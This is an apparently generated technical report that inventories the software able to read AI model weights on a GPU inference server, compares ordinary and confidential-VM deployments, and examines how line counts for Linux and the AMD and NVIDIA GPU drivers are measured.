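# Measuring the trusted software of an AI inference server: code size, closed binaries and vulnerability history

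## What an inference server trusts with model weights

An inference server is a computer that runs a trained AI model to answer requests. Its accelerators are chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that do the model's arithmetic. The server also holds a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them has the model. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that a thief can run or adapt a stolen model at negligible cost, while its owner spent months of engineering and millions of dollars training it.

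Model weights are only as safe as the software that can read them. On a typical server, that software runs to millions of lines of code, and vendors publish some of it only in compiled form. Security engineers have long used code size as a rough measure of risk. Applying that measure to an inference server requires defining some terms and listing the programs that handle the weights.

### The software on the server

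In a Linux server with NVIDIA GPUs, the host kernel (Linux) is the core of the operating system on the server's main processor. It allocates memory to every program, so it can read all of that memory. A kernel driver is code inside the host kernel that controls a device, such as a GPU or a network card, and it normally runs with the kernel's full privileges. Firmware is software that runs on a device's own processors.

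Ordinary programs run outside the kernel, in user space, and load shared code from user-space libraries. PyTorch and vLLM, two common packages for running models, run in user space, as does NVIDIA's CUDA library, which passes their requests to the driver. Operators often pack the serving program and its libraries into a container, a bundle that the host kernel isolates from other programs. A container has no kernel of its own, so a flaw in the host kernel can break that isolation. A CVE is the public identifier of one published vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use.

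### The path of the weights

The owner encrypts the weights before storing them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, gives a reference design in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, held by a separate key service, can encrypt the first. The storage software handles only encrypted data, so an attacker who breaks into it gets nothing usable. An attacker gains far more by breaking into the key service. The white paper describes an attacker who takes over the administrator account of the model owner's cloud and can then copy the encrypted file and, with one edit to the access policy, gain the right to decrypt it.

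When the service starts, a program called the loader obtains the key and, on an ordinary server, decrypts the weights into host memory, the main processor's working memory. The weights have to be decrypted somewhere because the arithmetic needs their actual values. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them not yet usable at the scale and speed of AI inference.

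From this moment, the loader can read the weights, and so can every library loaded into it, the host kernel, and every driver in the kernel, including drivers for devices unrelated to AI. On a rented virtual machine, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones, can read them too. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation for the AI company's hosted service, states that without special hardware protection, the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory. Software cannot reliably stop the kernel from reading the weights, because one kernel module can disable a protection that another provides. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host kernel cannot read it, but Jain and colleagues report that most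 inference runs without them.

Next, the serving program calls the CUDA library to copy the weights to the GPU. The library passes the request to the kernel driver, which sets up the transfer. The weights then travel over PCIe, the link between the main processor and its devices, and on most servers they are unencrypted. Jain and colleagues cite an attack named Hermes that rebuilt a neural network without loss from recorded PCIe traffic alone. Hermes taps the hardware, so an inventory of the server's software would not reveal this risk.

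The weights stay readable in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, and the GPU reads them again for every pass through the model. The driver and the GPU's firmware control which program may address which part of this memory, so both could read it. Programs that run on the GPU for the serving process can also read the weights, as they must to run the model. NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts access to this memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, because decrypting them on every pass would take too long.

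A raw copy of GPU memory is enough to steal a model's weights, because PyTorch and vLLM place them in large contiguous blocks in a predictable order, from which an attacker can work out where each layer of the network begins. The CloakLM defence scrambles this order. Jain and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who control the host operating system, the hypervisor or the firmware, because such attackers can defeat any scrambling done in software. The exclusion is reasonable, and these excluded components are the software whose size and vulnerability history matter in this report.

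### Trusted and trustworthy

Engineers call this software, together with the hardware underneath it, the trusted computing base. The classic definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, which set out how to rate computers that handle classified information. Its glossary defines the term as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system" that enforce a security policy, including hardware, firmware and software.

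A GPU driver that can read the weights belongs in the base, although a narrow reading of that wording might exclude it because its purpose is to make the GPU work rather than to protect anything. Under the rationale in the same document, designers must build the base so that everything outside it "need not be trusted to maintain protection", and a driver that can read the weights does have to be trusted. The Department of Defense acknowledged that, for general-purpose systems, the base may include the entire operating system.

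*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) draws the same boundary, separating a small amount of software and hardware on which security depends from a much larger amount that "can misbehave without affecting security". The paper adds that a failure outside the base may still cause the system to refuse access it should have granted, but never to grant access it should have refused.

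A trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that can break a stated security property by failing or by being malicious, so what it includes depends on the property. For model weights, the property is that no unauthorised person obtains a copy. The software that stores the encrypted weights is not part of this trusted computing base, because if it loses the file, the service stops but nobody learns the weights. It would be included if the aim were to keep the service running.

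Ross Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?*, a chapter of a standard textbook, adopts the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition that a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In the chapter's example, an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted, because the agency's security depends on him, but not trustworthy. GPU firmware is trusted in the same sense once an operator installs it, whether or not anyone outside the vendor has examined its code.

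A line count measures how much code is trusted. Using it to measure danger also requires an argument about how trustworthy that code is.

### The argument from size

One of the usual argument's two premises is that more code contains more flaws. *MicroHasTEE* (Krook, 2026), which presents a framework for programming secure microcontrollers, says in passing that a smaller trusted code base is desirable "since more code typically means more bugs". A blog post, *trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (2008), makes the stronger claim that a small security-critical code base is "inherently less faulty" than a large one. The post came from OK Labs, which had a commercial reason to favor this claim because its product, OKL4, could reduce the security-critical code to 20,000 lines.

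The other premise is that a flaw in trusted code can break the security of the whole system. This follows almost directly from the definition. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, write that a vulnerability in any component of the trusted computing base would endanger the security of Intel's SGX, a processor feature for isolating programs. Not every flaw has this effect, however. A driver bug that only crashes the server interrupts the service but doesn't give anyone the weights.

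Together the premises yield the conclusion that less trusted code is safer. A little arithmetic shows how much safer. Suppose usable flaws occur independently at a constant rate of *d* per line. A base of *N* lines then holds *dN* flaws on average, and the chance that it holds at least one is about 1 − e^(−*dN*). Take a rate of one per 100,000 lines, invented for the example:

- A base of 50,000 lines holds half a flaw on average and has a 39% chance of holding at least one.
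- A base of 5 million lines holds 50 on average, and it is practically certain to hold at least one.
- Halving the larger base leaves 25 on average, and the certainty is practically unchanged.

So if an attacker needs only one flaw, halving a large code base achieves little, unless having fewer flaws also makes each one slower to find. The big gain comes when the expected number of flaws approaches zero. The calculation also assumes the same flaw rate, *d*, for both systems. Code that experts have reviewed for years and code written in a hurry are unlikely to have the same rate, and a line count does not measure the difference.

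The Orange Book gives a different reason for keeping trusted code small, which is that small code can be examined thoroughly. It adopts three requirements from a 1972 study for the US Air Force by James P. Anderson's company. The mechanism that checks every access must resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. The Department of Defense warned that as the amount of trusted code grows, it becomes harder to be confident that the code does its job under all circumstances. It placed systems whose trusted base included most of the machine in its lower classes, reasoning that anything so complex cannot be tested exhaustively.

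On this reasoning, size matters because a larger program is harder to examine for flaws. Being short doesn't make a program safer until somebody has examined it. Cutting code also helps only if the result is small enough to review. A small team can read 20,000 lines closely, but cutting 28 million lines to 14 million still leaves too many for it to read.

### How researchers use line counts

Papers proposing new security designs regularly report a line count as evidence for them. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Drean, Jepsen and colleagues, 2024) presents Argos, a system that lets a client check whether a remote server computed correctly on encrypted data. A small program called a security monitor runs beneath the operating system and isolates the computation from it. The trusted base therefore excludes Linux and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer.

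| Component of an Argos server | Lines of code | In the trusted count? |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 28 million | No |
| BIOS | 1.5 million | No |
| Security monitor | 18,000 | Yes |
| Runtime (support code for the application) | 870, or 20,000 for a more general one | Yes |
| SEAL encryption library | 20,000 | Yes |
| Application | 1,000 to 20,000 | Yes |
| Processor microcode, system management code, security chip | Not public | No, treated as hardware |

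With the smaller runtime, the trusted code totals about 40,000 lines for one application and 60,000 for another. Drean and colleagues compare this with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that each have millions of lines of trusted code because they include a whole Linux kernel.

The contrast carries over to an inference server only in part. The total for Argos omits its last row because nobody outside the vendors can count it, and a GPU server depends on a good deal of closed firmware of its own. In addition, Argos protects only the correctness of the result. The client's data stays encrypted throughout, and the one secret on the machine, a signing key, sits in a separate chip. Weights must stay secret even while they are readable, and copying Argos's design would not achieve that.

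Other projects make the same argument. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) argues for relying on Arm's reference firmware, at 590,000 lines, rather than the Linux kernel, which it puts at 26 million. It also argues against confidential virtual machines that run Linux, because the guest kernel adds millions of lines back to the trusted base. For AI models on very small devices, *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) reports cutting the trusted code from 34,865 lines to 1,523, mostly by keeping the neural-network library out of the protected part of the chip.

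AI developers apply the idea to large models too. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a server on which only a small loader, running in its own virtual machine, handles decrypted weights. The rest of the serving software can change often without putting the weights at risk. The design still leaves the hypervisor and the physical data centre to the cloud provider, so the loader's size would understate what the owner of the weights has to trust.

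The published figures also depend heavily on what each author counts. Krook lists 36,587 trusted lines and says that the list omits the compiler and the standard C library. Yet C library code takes up 72 of the 233 kibibytes in the secure program image, nearly a third. The list also overcounts, because it includes all 13,258 lines of a Haskell library even though the program uses only one or two definitions from some files.

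Lines of code also differ in kind. *safeL4* (2026) describes an operating system kernel with 11,688 lines of Rust. Of these, 1,765 are "unsafe", meaning they can perform operations that the compiler does not check for memory safety. The paper cautions that code size does not fully represent the kernel's trusted base. Wang and Oswald accept size as a common measure of security but call it "difficult and unreasonable" to compare two designs by size alone.

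This leaves two questions for an inference server. Can anyone measure the size of its trusted software when some of it is public source code and some exists only as closed binaries? If so, does the measured size correspond to the risk that somebody will steal the weights?

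## Deciding which components count

For model weights, a component belongs in the inventory of trusted software if a malicious version of it could read the weights or send them out of the server. The test assumes that the attacker wrote the component and that everything else on the server works as designed. The component counts if the attacker could then obtain a copy of the weights.

Components with only indirect access to the weights count too. Boot firmware does most of its work before the weights reach the server's memory, but a malicious version could start an altered kernel that reads them. A disk could also supply an altered kernel, but it can be left off the list if the firmware verifies the kernel's signature before starting it, because the altered copy then never runs. The firmware stays on the list because it performs that check.

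### The example server

One example is a server with eight NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, Linux as the host operating system and one container that holds an inference program. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, used a machine of this kind with two AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists typical software for a newer server: version 595 of the GPU driver, CUDA 13.2, the SGLang inference program, and Docker to run the container.

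The inference program reads the weights by design and answers requests over the network, so it could export them. The CUDA libraries and NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs, run inside the same process and share its memory.

The container runtime is the software that creates the container and starts the program in it. Here it consists of Docker and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives the container access to the GPUs. The runtime has administrator rights on the host, so a malicious one could add its own library to the inference program or access the program's memory from outside.

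The host kernel can read all memory, and the GPU kernel driver shares its privileges. NVIDIA divides its Linux driver into five modules. The main one is nvidia.ko. nvidia-uvm.ko manages memory that the CPU and GPU share, and nvidia-peermem.ko lets network cards exchange data with GPU memory directly. nvidia-modeset.ko and nvidia-drm.ko handle displays. An inference server rarely has a display, but a loaded display module can read host memory as freely as nvidia.ko can. An operator who leaves both display modules unloaded has fewer trusted components to count.

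NVIDIA ships these modules in an open-source version and a proprietary one, built from the same underlying code. Blackwell GPUs and later generations work only with the open version. Both versions use the same user-space driver components.

GPU firmware controls access to GPU memory, so it counts. The same entry can include the firmware of the NVSwitch chips, which connect the eight GPUs and carry the weights whenever the inference program copies them between GPUs.

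*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a series of checks that begins with the boot firmware. The firmware verifies the bootloader's signature, the bootloader loads a kernel that must also pass a check, and the kernel verifies each driver. If the firmware skips the first check, the later ones can't be relied on. The firmware's System Management Mode code also keeps running beneath the operating system after start-up.

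The baseboard management controller is a small separate computer on the motherboard. It has its own network connection, which technicians use to administer the server remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that this gives technicians "full system access to everything in the node", including a virtual keyboard and screen and the ability to update firmware. Even if the controller can't read host memory itself, it could install boot firmware that can.

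Network cards are the hardest components to classify. A card reads and writes host memory without involving the main processor, a method called direct memory access. A unit in the processor, the IOMMU, can confine each device to the regions that the kernel assigns to it. If the kernel uses the IOMMU strictly and the programs encrypt their traffic, a malicious card sees only encrypted data and can at worst drop it. Without that confinement, the card's firmware could search host memory for the weights. Some operators also deliberately let the card read GPU memory directly by turning on GPUDirect RDMA. A cautious inventory includes the card until somebody has checked these settings.

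A server in a Kubernetes cluster, which assigns containers to machines automatically, has more components to consider. On a node for ordinary containers, NVIDIA's components include a manager for the kernel driver, a plugin that allocates GPUs and a monitoring service. The driver manager clearly counts, because whoever controls it can choose which driver the kernel loads. Programs that run outside the container without administrator rights don't count, because the kernel keeps them out of the inference program's memory.

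### The same server with a confidential virtual machine

If the owner of the weights doesn't want to trust the cloud company that owns the server, they can run the container in a confidential virtual machine, which has its own kernel (the guest kernel) and its own GPU driver. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, introduced with the Hopper generation, extends the virtual machine's protection to the GPU. In this mode, the GPU blocks outside access to most of its memory, and data that programs move into or out of this protected region over PCIe must be encrypted in transit.

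In NVIDIA's design, the guest first decrypts the owner's weight file in its own memory. It then encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the GPU and puts the result in a staging buffer, in memory that the host can also read. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data in bulk, fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them into the protected region.

Three small processors inside the GPU prepare all this. Gu and colleagues worked out their roles from NVIDIA's patents and the messages between the driver and the chip. On Hopper, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The guest's kernel driver supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP). The FSP checks NVIDIA's signature on the small first part of this firmware, and that part then checks the rest. The GSP initialises the GPU and manages its resources. It also agrees a master secret with the kernel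 driver, from which both derive their encryption keys, 44 on an H100.

The third processor, SEC2 (short for Secure Processor), verifies signed commands and erases memory that programs have released. It also appears to create the protected region and to sign the attestation report, which identifies the GPU and its firmware so that the owner can check both before releasing the key to the weights. Genuine firmware with a flaw can pass this check, because the verifier only compares the report with a list of approved values from NVIDIA. The firmware therefore still counts as trusted software, even with attestation.

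NVIDIA's engineers said in a talk that the FSP sets up confidential mode and performs attestation, but the company's patents assign these tasks to SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is correct because the firmware on all these engines is closed. They point out that the answer does not affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

The CUDA runtime and the CUDA user-mode driver, the library that communicates with the kernel driver, are also closed. To observe them, Gu and colleagues replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA calls, with a modified copy and recorded which keys CUDA used. They examined six routes by which data passes between the guest and the GPU and could assess five. The sixth, CUDA's own, carries the weights. The recorded keys were consistent with the encrypted crossing described above, but most of the work on this route happens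 inside closed code, and they rate its security as unknown.

### Which kernel and driver remain trusted

The guest kernel stays on the list because it manages the memory that holds the decrypted weights. The processor hides that memory from the host but not from the guest kernel. The guest's GPU driver also has kernel privileges. It negotiates the master secret and gives the CUDA user-mode driver its transfer keys, so a malicious GPU driver could decrypt every transfer or pass the keys to the host. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the guest effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

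The host kernel comes off the list because it can no longer read the weights in unencrypted form. It can't decrypt the guest's memory, and the staging buffer holds only encrypted data. The remaining possible route is the GPU, whose registers and memory an ordinary host can access through address windows on PCIe. Gu and colleagues scanned one 16-megabyte window on an H100, four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values, compared with 0.02%, at 1,042 positions, in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what each position does, and the researchers ask the company to explain why they remain accessible.

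The host does not always need the NVIDIA driver. In NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, the host binds the GPUs to vfio-pci, a generic Linux driver that gives a virtual machine control of a device, and the NVIDIA driver runs only in the guest.

The same design splits the container runtime. The part on the host can request a container but can't read what's inside it. Inside the guest, an agent starts the container and rejects commands that the owner's policy doesn't allow, while another program receives the secrets and decrypts the container image. Only the parts inside the guest count. If the owner runs Docker inside the guest instead, all of Docker counts.

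The list of trusted components no longer includes the host's boot firmware, but it does include the guest's virtual boot firmware. The host supplies this virtual firmware, and Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, advise treating it as untrusted until attestation has confirmed which version is running. They also add the security manager, a trusted intermediary between the guest and the platform that may be hardware or software, depending on the processor's maker.

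The management controller comes off the list because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, a GPU in confidential mode blocks all of the controller's paths to customer data and lets it read only basic health information. Network cards come off too, because they can read only memory that the guest has marked as shared, and GPUDirect RDMA doesn't work in confidential mode, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

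| Component | Ordinary server | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Inference program | Counts | Counts |
| CUDA libraries | Count | Count |
| Container runtime | Counts | Only the parts inside the guest |
| Host kernel | Counts | Does not count |
| Guest kernel | Not present | Counts |
| GPU kernel driver | Counts, in the host | Counts, in the guest |
| GPU firmware | Counts | Counts |
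| Boot firmware | Counts | Only the guest's virtual firmware |
| Security manager | Not present | Counts |
| Baseboard management controller | Counts | Does not count |
| Network cards | Count unless confined | Do not count |

Whether to count the NVSwitch chips in an eight-GPU server is a separate decision. On Hopper, one virtual machine can receive all eight GPUs and all four switches, but traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted, so the switches' firmware stays on the list. As of NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, Blackwell supported only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA has since raised this to eight on its B200 and B300 systems and encrypts the links between the GPUs, so a malicious switch would have access only to encrypted data.

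As the table shows, moving to a confidential virtual machine replaces the host's Linux kernel with the guest's on the list of trusted components. The number of trusted lines falls only if the owner picks a guest kernel smaller than the host's, and NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* does specify a stripped-down guest system. The move also exposes more of the guest's code to attack by the host, which Linux developers did not traditionally plan for. Reshetova and Bilbao warn that a misbehaving host can send malformed input through any interface the guest uses, including its device drivers, and may gain control of the guest kernel if the code isn't prepared for it.

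Other designs would shorten the list further. Intel's SGX isolates a single process instead of a whole virtual machine, which excludes even the kernel, but Wang and Oswald note that programmers must then split each application into trusted and untrusted parts. NVIDIA's confidential computing first decrypts the weights in the guest, whereas Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement in which only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights. Software on the main processor would then pass along encrypted data that it can't read, so the guest kernel, the kernel driver and the CUDA libraries there could come off the list, provided they couldn't make the accelerator release the weights. The accelerator's firmware would have to fetch the key itself, so more of the trust would rest on that firmware, which is closed in NVIDIA's case.

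All of these designs also depend on people and services outside the server. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service among the dangers that confidential computing doesn't cover. Such an administrator could approve releasing the key to a machine the thief controls, without touching any component in the table.

### How the property and the attacker move the boundary

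The list of components so far assumes the aim is secrecy. It changes if the aim is integrity, meaning that nobody can alter the model or its answers. A gateway that relays answers to users doesn't handle the weights, but it could rewrite the answers if it handles them unencrypted. In the confidential virtual machine, part of the host must also be counted again. The guest driver sends commands to the GSP through shared memory, and Gu and colleagues found that it encrypts the commands but not the pointers that mark which one comes next. A malicious host could change those pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands, even though it can't read the commands themselves.

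Almost every component counts for availability, meaning that the service keeps running. The host kernel can stop scheduling the guest, the management controller can cut the power, and a failed disk can lose the encrypted weights. Reshetova and Bilbao place denial of service outside their threat model because the host controls all the guest's resources. NVIDIA likewise trusts the platform operator for availability, but denies that operator access to the weights.

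Which components count depends just as much on where the attacker starts. Linux developers have traditionally assumed an attacker who runs an ordinary program on the machine or reaches it over a network, and have trusted the hardware, firmware and bootloader beneath the kernel. On the example server, an attacker running an ordinary program outside the container needs a flaw in a component such as the kernel, the GPU driver or the container runtime. An attacker who can only send prompts has to start with the inference program or the software that receives its requests. Taking over the inference program gives the attacker the weights immediately, without having to exploit any of the kernel's millions of lines of code. A confidential virtual machine doesn't help in that case, as NVIDIA acknowledges, because the vulnerable program is inside the protected area.

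A host administrator needs no flaw to attack the ordinary server, because they already control the host kernel. That kernel's line count and past vulnerabilities therefore don't measure the danger from this attacker. To attack the confidential virtual machine, the same administrator would have to find a flaw in the guest, the GPU firmware or the security manager, so the size of those components matters.

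Two correct counts of the same machine can therefore differ many times over. Suppose the guest kernel has 2 million lines, a number invented for this example, and the host kernel has 28 million, the figure Drean and colleagues give for Linux. The owner of the weights, who wants secrecy from the cloud company, counts 2 million lines of kernel code. A customer who wants the service to stay up counts both kernels, or 30 million lines, 15 times as many. Their counts are comparable only if the owner and the customer each state the property, the deployment and the attacker.

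For the example server, the security property is secrecy. The server runs in an ordinary deployment, without a confidential virtual machine, and the attacker starts without control of any listed component. We measure each component by up to three numbers: lines of source code where the vendor publishes it, bytes of compiled code where the vendor doesn't, and the number of published CVEs in either case.

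| Component | Lines | Bytes | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference program | | | |
| CUDA libraries | | | |
| Container runtime | | | |
| Host kernel | | | |
| GPU kernel driver | | | |
| GPU firmware | | | |
| Boot firmware | | | |
| Baseboard management controller | | | |
| Network cards | | | |

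## Counting source code in drivers and the host kernel

The host kernel and the GPU kernel driver both have public source code, so anyone can count the lines. But the totals published for Linux in 2026 range from 30 million to 43 million lines, and none of them is a count of the code that one server runs.

### How a line counter works

The program cloc is a common tool for counting the kernel's source code. Its web page, *Count Lines of Code*, describes it as counting blank lines, comment lines and physical lines of source code for each programming language. cloc identifies the language of each file in a directory, mostly from the file extension, and applies that language's rules for comments. It counts every line that is neither blank nor a comment as code. These are physical lines in the file, so a statement spread over three lines counts as three. cloc doesn't compile the code, so it can't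 be used to tell whether a line will ever run.

In June 2026, the blogger sk ran four line counters on the same copy of Linux 7.2-rc1, the first test release of version 7.2, for the post *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*.

| Counter | All lines | Code | Comments | Blank lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloc | 40.42 million | 30.51 million | 4.84 million | 5.07 million |
| tokei | 42.58 million | 32.36 million | 4.89 million | 5.33 million |
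| scc | 42.58 million | 32.45 million | 4.81 million | 5.32 million |
| wc -l | 43.18 million | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |

Comments and blank lines make up a quarter of cloc's total, so quoting a line count for Linux without saying whether it includes them leaves an uncertainty of 10 million lines.

The counters also differ in which files they include. cloc skipped about 2.1 million lines of device tree files, which describe the hardware of particular circuit boards, because it did not recognise the file type. When sk set it to count them as C, its totals came close to those of tokei and scc. The standard Unix command wc counts every line of every file regardless of language, including images and certificates.

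The counters label some text as code that is not part of a program. cloc's 30.5 million lines include 1.6 million of documentation, JSON and YAML (two formats for structured data). C, C headers, assembly and Rust, the languages of the kernel itself, account for 28.4 million. The total line counts from tokei and scc are within 2,159 lines of each other, but their code counts differ by 91,000, almost entirely because scc counts plain text files as code and tokei counts them as comments.

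Headers, which are files of shared definitions that other source files include, contribute 8.4 million of those 28.4 million lines. Many of their lines produce no machine instructions. Programs generate some headers, and cloc counts generated lines like any others. scc has options to exclude duplicate files and to count only unique lines, but neither would remove most generated definitions because each one has a different name.

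A count of the whole tree also includes code for every type of processor that Linux supports. *Zahlen, bitte! Linux* (Leemhuis, 2025) reports almost 4.4 million lines of processor-specific code in Linux 6.13. Only 493,010 were for x86, the type in the example server, and some of those were for older 32-bit chips. The tree also contains test programs and build scripts. In Linux 7.2-rc1, shell, Python and Perl files alone add 284,000 lines to cloc's count of code, and hardly any of these files run on a server that is answering requests.

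### The jump to 43 million lines

According to published figures, Linux 7.1 has 39.9 million lines, 30.1 million of them code, and Linux 7.2 has more than 43 million. Comparing these figures suggests that the kernel grew by over 3 million lines in about two months.

Most of that jump is a change of method. sk also ran three of the counters on Linux 7.1, with these results:

| Counter | Linux 7.1 | Linux 7.2-rc1 | Growth |
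|---|---|---|---|
| tokei | 42,021,677 | 42,584,526 | 562,849 |
| scc | 42,019,634 | 42,582,367 | 562,733 |
| wc -l | 42,606,918 | 43,179,595 | 572,677 |

The real growth was therefore about 0.57 million lines, or 1.3%. Subtracting a similar amount from cloc's 40.4 million for Linux 7.2-rc1 gives roughly 39.9 million, so the lower published figure almost certainly came from cloc, while the higher one matches wc. The remaining difference of about 2.7 million lines is mainly the device tree files that cloc skips and the non-source files that only wc includes.

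Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) attributes the 43 million figure to cloc, citing Michael Larabel of the news site Phoronix. That attribution is probably wrong, because cloc counts fewer than 43 million lines in this tree even with the device tree files added.

The same confusion makes Linux appear to have shrunk. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reported 40,063,856 lines for Linux 6.14-rc1, including documentation, comments and blank lines. A year later, Phoronix reported 39.2 million for Linux 7.0-rc1, but that figure came from cloc rather than a count of every line.

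The kernel's growth looks much steadier when we compare only counts that include everything. The kernel grew from 40.06 million lines in 6.14-rc1 to 42.61 million in 7.1, seven versions later, which is about 0.36 million lines per version. Leemhuis had given an average of roughly 0.4 million.

Leemhuis calls the number of lines a "miserable yardstick" and gives the example of removing rarely used drivers from the kernel. The total would fall, but people who need those drivers would maintain them elsewhere and run the same code on the same machines. Experienced kernel maintainers would no longer review every change to that code, and the project's automated tests would no longer cover it.

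### AMD's driver and NVIDIA's

NVIDIA's kernel driver is outside the Linux tree, whereas AMD's is the largest single driver in it. According to sk, AMD's driver has about 6.35 million lines in Linux 7.2-rc1, covering both graphics and computing and probably including comments and blank lines. *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines of Code*, a Phoronix article from February 2026, reports 6.05 million lines for Linux 7.0, of which 5.20 million were code, 0.63 million comments and 0.21 million blank. If the proportions have held, the newer driver has about 5.5 million lines of code.

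Much of this consists of register definitions. A register is a small storage location on a chip that a driver reads or writes to control the hardware, and a definition names the register's address or one setting within it. In early 2025, Leemhuis counted about 5 million lines of headers for AMD's modern graphics chips. Most of these lines add nothing to the compiled driver, because a definition has no effect unless another line uses its name. Kernel developers were discussing whether to move the unused definitions out of the kernel source tree. Leemhuis expected this to shrink the source enormously but improve security only marginally, if at all.

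NVIDIA's open modules had about 1 million lines when the company first published them in 2022. *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis* (2025), a blog post about driver version 580.95.05, gives a total of about 935,000:

| Part of the source | Lines |
|---|---|
| Core GPU driver | More than 500,000 |
| Linux interface layer, including memory management | More than 200,000 |
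| Shared libraries | More than 150,000 |
| Display | More than 85,000 |

The total is approximate because it is the sum of four rounded minimums. The post also lists one file, nv.c, at 159,862 lines, which is clearly an error because it gives only 38,762 lines for all 59 C files in the module that contains it. The larger number may be the file's size in bytes. The total is still close to the 2022 figure, and operators can check it for their own version because NVIDIA publishes the source with every driver release.

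AMD's driver is nearly seven times as large as NVIDIA's, but the ratio is little help in judging which is riskier. Without its 5 million lines of headers, AMD's driver would have about 1.35 million lines, less than one and a half times NVIDIA's total. Even that comparison is uneven, because NVIDIA's total still includes headers, which make up 1,156 of the 1,391 files in the shared libraries.

NVIDIA has also moved much of its driver code into the closed GSP firmware, which source-counting tools can't measure. The remaining code in the open modules supports nine generations of GPU, from Maxwell in 2014 to Blackwell, but the example server uses only one generation. To avoid counting code for unused GPUs, *Glider* (2014), which proposes a smaller GPU driver, removes that code by hand before comparing sizes. It also reports the count with and without headers.

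The comparison fails for the example server because a count of the Linux tree includes all of the AMD driver and none of NVIDIA's. The server runs NVIDIA's driver, and its kernel does not need to load AMD's because the server has no AMD GPU.

### From the source tree to the code in use

*CVEs*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, states that any one system uses only a small subset of the source tree. The build configuration determines which files are compiled, the running kernel loads some of the resulting modules, and the workload executes some of the functions in those modules.

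*Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues, 2013) measured most of these steps on a web server running Ubuntu 12.04 and Linux 3.2. The kernel is much larger now, so the proportions are more useful today than the absolute numbers.

**Build configuration.** Linux had more than 11,000 build options at the time of that study, and *Wayfinder* (2026) gives about 20,000 today. Most options control whether to build a feature into the kernel, build it as a module the kernel can load later, or leave it out. Ubuntu's maintainers could not know what hardware or software their users had, so they turned on as much as possible, with 1,537 options built in and 3,142 built as modules.

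With these settings, the compiler processed 8,670 source files, whose functions had 6.08 million lines. Modules made up 63 of the 73 megabytes of compiled output, so most of the code was in files that the kernel might never load.

Kurmus and colleagues then built a kernel for this one server. They ran the web server on Ubuntu's kernel with tracing turned on from early in the boot process and recorded which kernel functions ran. Their software matched those functions to source lines and worked out which build options each line required. A solver then found a configuration that met all these requirements. The tailored kernel had 85% fewer lines and served web pages at nearly the same speed.

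| Measure | Ubuntu's kernel | Tailored kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Build options turned on | 4,679 | 495 |
| Source files compiled | 8,670 | 1,121 |
| Functions | 230,916 | 34,880 |
| Lines in those functions | 6,080,858 | 895,513 |
| Lines an unprivileged program could reach | 2,403,022 | 425,361 |

Leemhuis reports that a desktop installation of Debian 12.8 in a virtual machine loads just over a hundred of about four thousand kernel modules. On physical hardware the number quickly doubles, but it is still only around 5% of the total.

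Counting loaded modules can understate the trusted code, because Linux loads some modules on demand. It generally doesn't load drivers for absent hardware, but an ordinary program can cause it to load a network protocol or file system. Kurmus and colleagues describe a flaw in RDS, a rarely used network protocol. An exploit released in 2010 used the flaw to give an ordinary user higher privileges. Ubuntu's standard kernel included RDS even on machines where nobody used it, while the tailored kernels left it out. An operator who doesn't want to build a kernel can instead block further module loading with a single command after startup, but must load the GPU driver first.

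The trace of the Ubuntu web server contained 8,320 distinct executed functions, or 3.6% of the functions compiled. The tracing tool could not record a small amount of code, such as interrupt handling.

In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) counted executed lines instead. They ran processor, network, memory and file-writing tests on Linux 5.4 for ten minutes each. Programs running directly on the host executed 63,163 kernel lines, or 7.8% of the 806,318 that their coverage tool measured. The 806,318 total is far smaller than the source tree because the tool counts only lines compiled into instructions in that build.

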